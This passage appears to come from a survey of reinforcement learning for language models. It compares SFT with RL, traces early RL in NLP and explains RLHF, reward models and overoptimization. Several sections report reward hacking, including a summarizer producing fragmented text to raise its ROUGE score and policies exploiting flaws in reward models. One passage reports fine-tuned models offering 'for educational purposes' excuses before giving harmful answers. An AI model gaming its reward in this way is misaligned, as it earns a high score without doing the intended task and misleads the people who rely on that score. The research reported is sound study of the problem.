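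Swamy and colleagues tested this claim on summarization, using human preference data. They trained one group of models directly on stored comparisons with DPO. For the other group, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers used DPO to train the language model on the best and worst. Both groups started from the same SFT model and used the same loss and settings. When GPT-4o judged the summaries, the models trained on their own summaries won more often. The gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data.

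This result is puzzling because the reward model contains no information that the comparisons lack. The paper proves that both routes lead to the same model if optimization is perfect and if reward models and language models can represent the same preferences. It attributes the gap to a simple reward model being easier to learn, and to training against it, which restricts the search to language models that are optimal for some simple reward. As evidence, it reports that much smaller reward models picked out good summaries nearly as well as full-sized ones.

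If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when checking is no easier than writing. In one test of this, with two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about 1 point. In another, it disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that a person wrote. Anyone able to check a summary this way must have the reference, and could simply copy it.

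However, both tests changed more than the difficulty of checking. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. A reward model that can't see the reference will also predict ROUGE-L poorly, and training against a poor reward model wouldn't help under any theory. The study also compared two ways of learning from preferences, so it supports the case against pure imitation only by analogy. The most important limit is that the argument assumes checking is easier than writing, which may not be true for some work, such as long-term research plans. The argument is stronger when the check comes from outside the training data. For example, a test suite provides information about new programs that no set of example programs contains.

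### Surpassing the examples

A model that perfectly imitates people who are right 70 percent of the time is also right 70 percent of the time. Its SFT loss is already at its minimum, so any change that made the model more accurate would raise the loss. The same change would increase the average reward if the model were rewarded for correct answers.

This argument is right about the loss function, but an imitator can still beat its examples. If the demonstrators were right 70 percent of the time on every question, an imitator that always gave its most probable answer would be right every time. Developers can also discard wrong demonstrations before training, and a model can apply a method to problems that its examples never covered, as with Countdown. But choosing the most probable answer doesn't help when most demonstrators make the same mistake, and discarding wrong answers requires someone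 to score them. Neither approach helps with problems that no demonstrator can solve.

### Does imitation only memorize?

Chu and colleagues, whose paper gave this debate its slogan, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, under one set of rules and tested it under another. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to navigate city streets using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

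| Task under the new rules | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures count correct individual steps. SFT lowered every score and reinforcement learning raised every score, although by only about three points in the card game. The methods differed in more than the loss, because reinforcement learning started from an SFT checkpoint and trained the model to revise its answers over several turns using a verifier's messages.

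Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure of SFT and found a cause. In their Sokoban training examples, the names of the moves never changed. When a new prompt asked for numbers in place of "up" and "down", the model's success rate fell to zero. When the team kept the same prompt but accepted the old words, success returned to 93 percent, which showed that the model could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction. Varying the names during training raised success with unfamiliar names to between 84 and 92 percent.

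Even with varied prompts, the model succeeded only 7 percent of the time on Chu's own test of the card game, where face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Adding written reasoning to the examples raised the success rate to 89 percent, compared with 80 percent for reinforcement learning. The lack of reasoning in the original examples therefore seems to matter more here than the fixed prompts. The added reasoning came from a model that the team had first trained on the same game with reinforcement learning.

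The length of training also matters. After one pass through 20,480 mathematics solutions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in Ren and colleagues' study had improved in mathematics but gained little in other subjects, and on some tests it got worse. After eight passes, its coding score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 percent and its science score from 44.1 to 63.3 percent. Scores outside mathematics often fell before they rose, so researchers who stop training early can mistake a temporary drop for a permanent limit. Training on lower-quality solutions did lasting damage and reduced the coding score to 20.4 percent. Even training on the good examples weakened safety, as the models wrote justifications such as "for educational purposes" and then gave harmful answers.

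RL may also generalize better than SFT because of the problems it learns from. GRPO learns only from problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others, so it concentrates on those of medium difficulty. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) attribute part of RL's advantage to this effect in models that handle images, and propose filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap.

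Hou and colleagues published the most thorough rebuttal in November 2026. They point out that earlier comparisons gave SFT far less data. Their reinforcement learning run sampled eight answers per problem, while a typical SFT dataset has one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse. With 39,000 correct answers, as many as the reinforcement learning run had produced, SFT came close. When they added 98,000 incorrect answers to match the total number of samples, SFT did about as well. They suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps.

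The best dataset of this size outperformed reinforcement learning, but 90 percent of it came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced, and the other 10 percent came from a larger model. On a second base model, the best mixture was an even split, and it essentially tied with reinforcement learning, 42.6 to 42.5. Since the team compared several mixtures on the same benchmarks, choosing the best one probably overstates the performance of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) slightly.

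Some of the original gap may also come from how the answers were formatted. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the reinforcement learning model scored 45.7 percent, and a model trained on one answer per problem from the larger model scored 1.1 percent. Random guessing would score about 10 percent, so the second model was probably giving answers in a form the grading program couldn't read. This one test accounts for almost 4 points of the difference between the two models' twelve-task averages.

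### Forgetting

Training on a new task can damage abilities a model already has (catastrophic forgetting). The evidence for reinforcement learning is stronger here. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task at a time and measured the average change on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. The SFT examples were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The tasks in the table are IFEval (precise instruction following), MMLU (general knowledge) and Countdown. All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

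| Model | Trained task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

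More careful tuning didn't remove the difference. In a separate test of SFT on the model's own initial answers, cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after five times as many passes through the data.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT gained accuracy but weakened older abilities.

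Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the original model. Suppose a model gives 40 percent probability to correct answer A, 10 percent to correct answer B and 50 percent to wrong answers. Keeping only correct samples leaves A at 80 percent and B at 20. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is log 2, or about 0.69, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the SFT examples all use B, the resulting model is also always right, but the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3.

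Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this distance predicts forgetting by training a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many solutions were equally accurate. The KL divergence from the original network explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models it explained 71 percent. They also calculated the perfectly accurate set of labels closest to the original small network, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments, so KL divergence is better seen as a useful but imperfect predictor.

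Both teams attribute the difference mainly to training on the model's own fresh text. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science task. Reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that trained on wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues likewise found that plain REINFORCE caused little forgetting, but their evidence is weaker because the model also learned little in some runs.

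Samples don't have to be fully fresh to reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. The model matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. They call this iterative SFT, and it is also expert iteration, which counts as reinforcement learning when the rounds are short. In both studies, SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning also reduced forgetting.

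### Which arguments survive

Imitation generalizes well with varied prompts, written reasoning and enough training, so the claim that SFT memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes is wrong as a general rule. These rebuttals strengthen the argument that imitation alone cannot surpass its examples, because the best SFT results of Lin, Hou and their colleagues relied on text from models trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation can pass on what such a model has learned, but something else has to produce the better examples first.

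Schulman and Goldberg's argument also holds as a reason to train on feedback about the model's own answers. It doesn't show that this feedback must come through a policy gradient, and it fails if the reward doesn't penalize wrong guesses. The argument from checking holds for tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, although the evidence that it explains the advantage of reinforcement learning comes mainly from one summarization task. The argument from compounding error is the weakest of the four for ordinary text, where a model can learn from examples to correct itself. Compounding error matters more when a model acts through tools over hundreds of steps, because a deleted file or a sent message may be impossible to undo.

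## Reinforcement learning in natural language processing before ChatGPT

Researchers were trying to improve on imitation years before ChatGPT. Many worked in natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with building and studying programs that handle human language. NLP researchers divided text generation into tasks, such as translating a sentence or summarizing an article, and usually trained a separate model for each. A dataset paired every input with a *reference*, an output that a person wrote. After training, a program scored the model's outputs on new inputs by comparing them with the references.

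### Scoring text against a reference

BLEU, the usual metric for translation, measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also appear in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the usual metric for summarization, measures how much of the reference's wording the output reproduces, counting either single words (ROUGE-1) or pairs of words (ROUGE-2). Researchers usually report BLEU and ROUGE on a scale from 0 to 100.

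Neither metric measures meaning. Suppose the reference is "the bank will close on Monday". The output "the bank will close on Sunday" gets a BLEU score of 76, although it names the wrong day. The output "the bank closes on Monday" is correct but scores 0, because it shares no sequence of three words with the reference. BLEU is more useful over a whole test set, where a few such errors matter less.

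*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described two ways ordinary training failed to prepare a model for this kind of test. First, the cross-entropy loss scores one word at a time, while BLEU and ROUGE score the finished text. Second, errors compound when the model continues from its own words instead of the reference's, a problem the paper called exposure bias.

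Training directly on the metric doesn't work with ordinary gradients. Raising a word's probability from 0.40 to 0.41 usually leaves the output unchanged, so the score stays the same and its derivative is zero. When the change makes the model choose another word, the score jumps. REINFORCE avoids this difficulty because it requires only the score of a sampled text, not its derivative. It also trains the model on its own words, so it seemed to solve both problems.

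### MIXER

Ranzato and his colleagues at Facebook could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time, because a model that starts with random weights almost never writes a sentence worth rewarding.

The MIXER algorithm starts with cross-entropy training. It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps cross-entropy for the rest. In later rounds, it extends REINFORCE backward by two or three words at a time until it covers the whole sentence. MIXER's developers tested it on translating TED talk subtitles from German to English, writing headlines from the first sentence of a news article, and captioning images. One comparison method, Data as Demonstrator, feeds the model some of its own words during training but uses no reward.

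| Task and metric | Cross-entropy | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, Data as Demonstrator achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain, so training on the model's own words may have mattered more there than the reward. For headlines, the reward clearly helped, but partly by fitting the model to one metric. Training for ROUGE lowered the headlines' BLEU score from 8.16 to 5.80, while training for BLEU raised it to 9.32.

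### Better scores without better text

Google tried reinforcement learning on a much larger translation system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model trained first with cross-entropy on 36 million English–French sentence pairs, which took six days on 96 GPUs. Google then trained it for about three more days on a combination of cross-entropy and a reward called GLEU. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that the output and the reference have in common, as a share of all such sequences in the output or in the reference, whichever share is lower. A sentence can get partial credit where BLEU would give it zero. In the bank example, GLEU still scores the translation with the wrong day higher, by 0.78 to 0.33.

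Reinforcement learning raised the French BLEU score from 38.95 to 39.92 but barely changed the German score, which went from 24.67 to 24.60. Google then combined eight French models and asked people to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning raised the combined models' BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but their average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Google's researchers suggested that the sample was small, that the BLEU gain was too slight for raters to notice, or that BLEU doesn't match what people value in a translation. The raters did notice larger differences, giving an older kind of system 3.87 and human translators 4.82.

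Some of the BLEU gain could also be achieved without reinforcement learning, by changing how the software searched for translations. On the development sentences, reinforcement learning added 1.7 points when the software simply searched for the most probable translation, but only 0.8 after the team adjusted the search to favor complete translations. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

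*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) found a more serious problem. The Salesforce team trained a summarization model on about 287,000 news articles, then continued training with ROUGE as the reward. The baseline was the score of the summary the model wrote by always choosing its most probable word. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

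| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of an article about a Formula One race ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the cross-entropy model's summary, because fragments can still contain the right words. This is an early case of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Keeping cross-entropy in the objective prevented it, since that loss penalizes text that doesn't read like the references. The combined model was better than the cross-entropy model on every measure, although raters saw only a modest improvement.

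### Learning from users' ratings

A group around Stefan Riezler at Heidelberg University had a different reason for using reinforcement learning. Reference translations are expensive, but users of a translation service might be willing to rate what they see, and the group wanted to train models on such ratings. A user normally sees only one translation of each sentence, so the model gets a rating for that translation but not for the alternatives. The group called this bandit feedback.

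The early experiments simulated the user. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) used BLEU to score translations against a reference, but showed the system only the score. The system improved about as much as systems with more informative feedback. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) extended the method to neural networks in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*.

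Feedback from real users was harder to learn from. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers had given to 69,412 product titles translated into Spanish. Training on these ratings didn't improve BLEU. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles, and their ratings didn't correlate with the customers'. One title for bean seeds got one star from customers and an average of 4.66 from the experts. Customers may have been rating the product or the purchase rather than the translation. The experts also didn't agree well with each other.

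Clicks were more useful feedback than star ratings. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the team rewarded translations that used the words from the search. This improved both BLEU scores and measures specific to the search task.

A smaller study collected ratings more carefully. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had 16 students rate 800 translations of TED talks on a five-point scale. They corrected for harsh and lenient raters and trained a network to predict the ratings. They then used its predictions as the reward for new translations, which is close to the procedure later known as RLHF. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1. A version that learned from comparisons between two translations reached 27.8.

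With unlimited rewards computed from hidden references, the same model reached 32.5, so training on the human ratings achieved about a fifth of the possible gain. Replacing the 800 human ratings with BLEU scores for the same translations gave almost the same result, 28.2, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain most of the gap. The bigger limit was probably how little a network can learn about translation quality from 800 examples, even with the 90,000 automatically scored translations from other domains that the team added.

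### Whether the reward mattered at all

By 2018, the results of using reinforcement learning in translation conflicted. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, called the method unstable but used it to set a record on a standard Chinese–English test. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, described the successes as isolated and hard to repeat with stronger models.

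In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) asked whether the gains came from the reward at all. They trained a German–English model with REINFORCE and a BLEU reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward contains no information, and its expected gradient is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But each update raises the probability of the word the model sampled, which is usually one it already favored. Over many updates, the distribution becomes more concentrated on its top choices. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect and suspected that it accounted for part of the improvement in BLEU.

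They also tested whether REINFORCE could promote a correct word that the model ranked low. They took 1,000 real next-word distributions from a translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and gave the correct token the highest reward. After 100,000 updates, that token became the most probable only if it had started second. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly changed even after a million updates. When the translation model's top choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

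Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed the broader conclusion. They separated two situations that earlier work had mixed together. In one, the model had already learned from the same TED talks that supplied the rewards, and reinforcement learning added only about 0.5 BLEU. In the other, the model came from a different domain and had to adapt to the talks:

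| Training on the TED talks | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training is a related method that compares several sampled translations. A constant reward added at most about 0.1 BLEU in this setting, although it concentrated the distribution more than any other method. The reward therefore mattered when it gave the model new information. Choshen's result still looks right for the more common case, in which researchers computed the reward from references much like those the model had already learned from. The last row also weakens the case for the method, because training the model to imitate references worked better when they were available.

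### The answer from RL4LMs

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues gave a more favorable answer in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. They released RL4LMs, a software library for training language models with reinforcement learning, and compared methods on seven tasks, including translation, summarization, dialogue and describing tables. The models had 117 or 220 million parameters, which was small even for the time.

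The paper's summary states that reinforcement learning is generally better than supervised training at matching human preferences, but its detailed results support a narrower claim. By automatic metrics, reinforcement learning alone beat supervised training on two of the seven tasks, while supervised training followed by reinforcement learning beat supervised training alone on six. Human raters confirmed an advantage for the combined method on only three of the five tasks they judged.

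Results depended heavily on the model that reinforcement learning started from. The untrained model did badly at one task, writing a sentence using a given set of words, and applying reinforcement learning to it produced text that repeated parts of the input. Starting from a supervised model reduced the problem.

Ramamurthy and colleagues also measured how much a KL-divergence penalty for moving away from the starting model protects against reward hacking. In one task, the model had to continue a film review, and a classifier scored how positive the continuation was. The model scored 0.54 with supervised training and 0.60 with PPO and the penalty. Without the penalty, PPO reached 0.84, but the text became less natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 33.8 to 41.9.

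### Why the gains stayed small

In 2021, *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* still described deep reinforcement learning for language as "in its infancy" compared with supervised learning. Researchers attributed this to the models they started from, the number of possible actions and the metrics.

Ranzato's tests of plain REINFORCE and Choshen's simulations showed that weak starting models caused some failures. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the extreme case for training with verifiers, in which a model with no chance of a correct answer never starts to learn. But a stronger starting model didn't guarantee a bigger gain. Google's system was among the strongest of its time, and a model that already imitates the references well has little left to learn from a reward based on them.

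The large number of possible actions is a less convincing explanation. Choshen and colleagues contrasted vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens with the few moves in a video game. Ramamurthy and colleagues considered this a main cause of instability and designed an algorithm, NLPO, that rules out unlikely tokens during sampling. NLPO did better than PPO on most tasks, but on the film-review test it scored only 0.611 to PPO's 0.602. Training has in effect already ruled out most tokens. Ranzato and colleagues estimated that their trained model was in effect choosing among about 50 words at each step, compared with 10,000 for an untrained one. Reinforcement learning also works on Microsoft AI's 2026 model, whose vocabulary is far larger.

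The evidence against the metrics is the strongest. Google and Salesforce both raised the score they trained for, so neither a weak start nor too many actions can explain why readers saw no improvement or preferred the older output. A reward closer to human judgment was the natural alternative, and Ramamurthy and colleagues tried one on a small scale. They trained a reward model on people's choices between 417 pairs of sentences and compared it with METEOR, another metric based on references. In a new round of comparisons, people preferred sentences from the language model trained with the reward model over those from the one trained with METEOR, by 682 to 587.

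## RLHF: reward learned from human preferences

Reward models came to NLP from research on games and robots. Researchers in those fields had been learning rewards from human ratings and comparisons for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, was interested in goals that people can recognize but can't easily specify or demonstrate, such as having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple handwritten reward for such a task often leads to reward hacking. The team connected this to a broader worry that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from people's values.

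### From backflips to instructions

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behavior. One network learned to predict the choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a second network using those predictions as the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in less than an hour from 900 comparisons. On eight simulated robotics tasks with known rewards, 700 comparisons gave nearly the same performance as training on the real reward.

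When the team collected the comparisons only at the start of training, the predictor captured just part of the real goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley went on endlessly. The team concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the program's behavior changes.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue a passage in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were "smart copiers" that mostly reproduced whole sentences from the source. The researchers had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way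 to be accurate. Labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries, but not to the first three sentences of the source.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked more closely with their labelers and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times as large. Part of the advantage came from summary length, which explained about a third of the gap between the two methods in a larger model. The team also couldn't afford the most informative baseline, a supervised model trained on good demonstrations that cost as much to collect as the comparisons.

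InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the range of requests made by OpenAI's customers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labelers. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of this improvement came from SFT, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. A comparison with an SFT model of the same size better measures what the reward model and reinforcement learning added, and labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT in 73 percent of those comparisons.

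Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of NLP datasets rewritten as instructions. The two resulting models beat the same SFT model only 27 and 30 percent of the time. NLP datasets tended to contain tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18 percent of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming, for which the previous decade's reference-based metrics were least useful, made up about 57 percent.

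### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced six to 36 pairwise comparisons. Labelers rank answers rather than grade them because people are more consistent when comparing two things than when assigning numbers, as both Christiano's and Ziegler's teams had found.

The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model. Its last layer, which would produce a probability for every token, gives way to one that produces a single number, the score r for an answer. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a predicted preference:

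P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that a person prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Chess ratings work the same way. A gap of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 points in the Elo system.

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B and the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

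The formula puts all answers on one scale, which loses information about disagreement. If half the labelers strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero, the same as if no labeler had a preference. Labelers often disagree, and InstructGPT's agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Its reward models correctly predicted 72 percent of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on, and 70 percent of those made by other labelers.

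### The KL penalty

The last step is reinforcement learning with PPO. The reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model that training started from:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Since log 20 is about 3, the penalty is about 0.3. The average penalty over the model's own answers equals β times the KL divergence from the reference model.

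Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the model from settling on a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, where the reward model's scores are more reliable.

The policy that maximizes this combined reward has an exact form:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of one half, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy then writes the answer with the higher reward 73 percent of the time if β = 1, and more than 99.99 percent of the time if β = 0.1. A small β therefore makes the policy depend heavily on small differences in the reward model's scores.

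### What happens when training goes too far

A reward model only approximates people's judgment, so at some point raising its score stops improving the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured where that point lies. Asking people to judge thousands of checkpoints would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained language models to raise the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model.

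The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. By this formula, the gold score peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and falls back to its starting value when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The peak was higher for larger reward models and for those trained on more data, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The experiments gave no equally clean law for the amount of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists such a law as missing.

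Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. The gold score again rose and then fell, along a slightly different curve. They fitted that curve to results for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000. Overoptimization therefore comes from choosing answers by an imperfect score, whether with PPO or another method.

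The KL penalty slowed the model's movement away from the starting model but, surprisingly, didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. Even if it holds more generally, the penalty is still useful to a developer who can't see the gold score.

These experiments used a reward model in place of human judgment, so they can't show how far real human judgment diverges from a reward model's scores. Stiennon and colleagues ran a smaller test with human labelers, who preferred summaries from light optimization to those of the starting model. Under heavy optimization the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

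### "Just barely RL"

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used this weakness to argue that RLHF hardly deserves its name. His post *RLHF is just barely RL* asks readers to imagine training AlphaGo by RLHF. People would look at pairs of Go positions and say which they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, a network would imitate this "vibe check", and AlphaGo would learn to play moves that lead to positions the network likes. Karpathy gives two reasons why this would fail:

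1. The reward measures what looks good to people, while the real goal is to win the game.
2. Training soon finds positions that are bad but that the network happens to score very highly, because they are unlike anything in its training data.

He says both problems also affect chatbots. A model might start answering "The the the the the the" because the reward model mistakenly gives that answer a high score. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but with further training the chatbot finds new ones that score just as well. They therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep improving until it beat the best human players.

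Gao's and Stiennon's results are good evidence that training finds flaws in the reward model. The gap between approval and the real goal matters more for some tasks than for others. People can misjudge the value of a Go position, a proof, or a program, but for a poem or a polite refusal, the reader's judgment is much closer to being the goal itself.

Christiano and colleagues had also come close to running Karpathy's thought experiment, on seven Atari games. Agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons made substantial progress on most of the games, though often less than agents trained on the real score. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. On the driving game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained the same way on the real score, because people rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking other cars before it had overtaken any. Human judgment can therefore be a better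 or worse guide than the real score. None of these results approaches AlphaGo's superhuman play, which is the comparison Karpathy cares about.

Karpathy's argument explains well why RLHF can't run for long, but RLHF with PPO still passes both tests for reinforcement learning, because the training text comes from the current model and a score drives the update. The tests don't cover whether the score is good. Karpathy still calls RLHF useful, mainly because people find it easier to pick the best of several poems about paperclips than to write one. He also wrote, a month before OpenAI released o1, that nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards on a language model, in an open domain and at scale.

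Other critics object to the structure of the problem rather than the reward. In a December 2024 interview with Lambert on Interconnects, the researcher Finbarr Timbers said that RLHF isn't "true reinforcement learning" because it involves so little exploration. A program learning an Atari game starts with no knowledge and must discover how to play, while RLHF starts from a model that already writes decent answers and penalizes it for straying from them. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the training that followed DeepSeek R1. It argues that if the state is only the text so far, and one reward is split equally among all the tokens, the problem reduces to a bandit and GRPO to repeated SFT on filtered samples.

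These descriptions are largely accurate. Ouyang and colleagues call their setup "a bandit environment", and *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) finds no marked algorithmic difference between RLHF and the earlier work on learning translation from user feedback. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a bandit problem is a special case of a Markov decision process, so it is still a reinforcement learning problem, though a simple one. Repeated training on a model's own filtered samples also passes the two tests. The structural objection would rule out most of the reinforcement learning that developers apply to language models, including the methods Karpathy was asking for.

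### "Just style"

Another criticism of RLHF is that it only changes how answers look. Lambert replies in *Beyond "Just Style"* that style is part of what people value in information, which is why a new book can sell well by retelling known history. He also cites Starling Beta, a model that climbed ten places in Arena after training that used only reward modeling and PPO. Arena ranks chatbots using people's votes between anonymous models.

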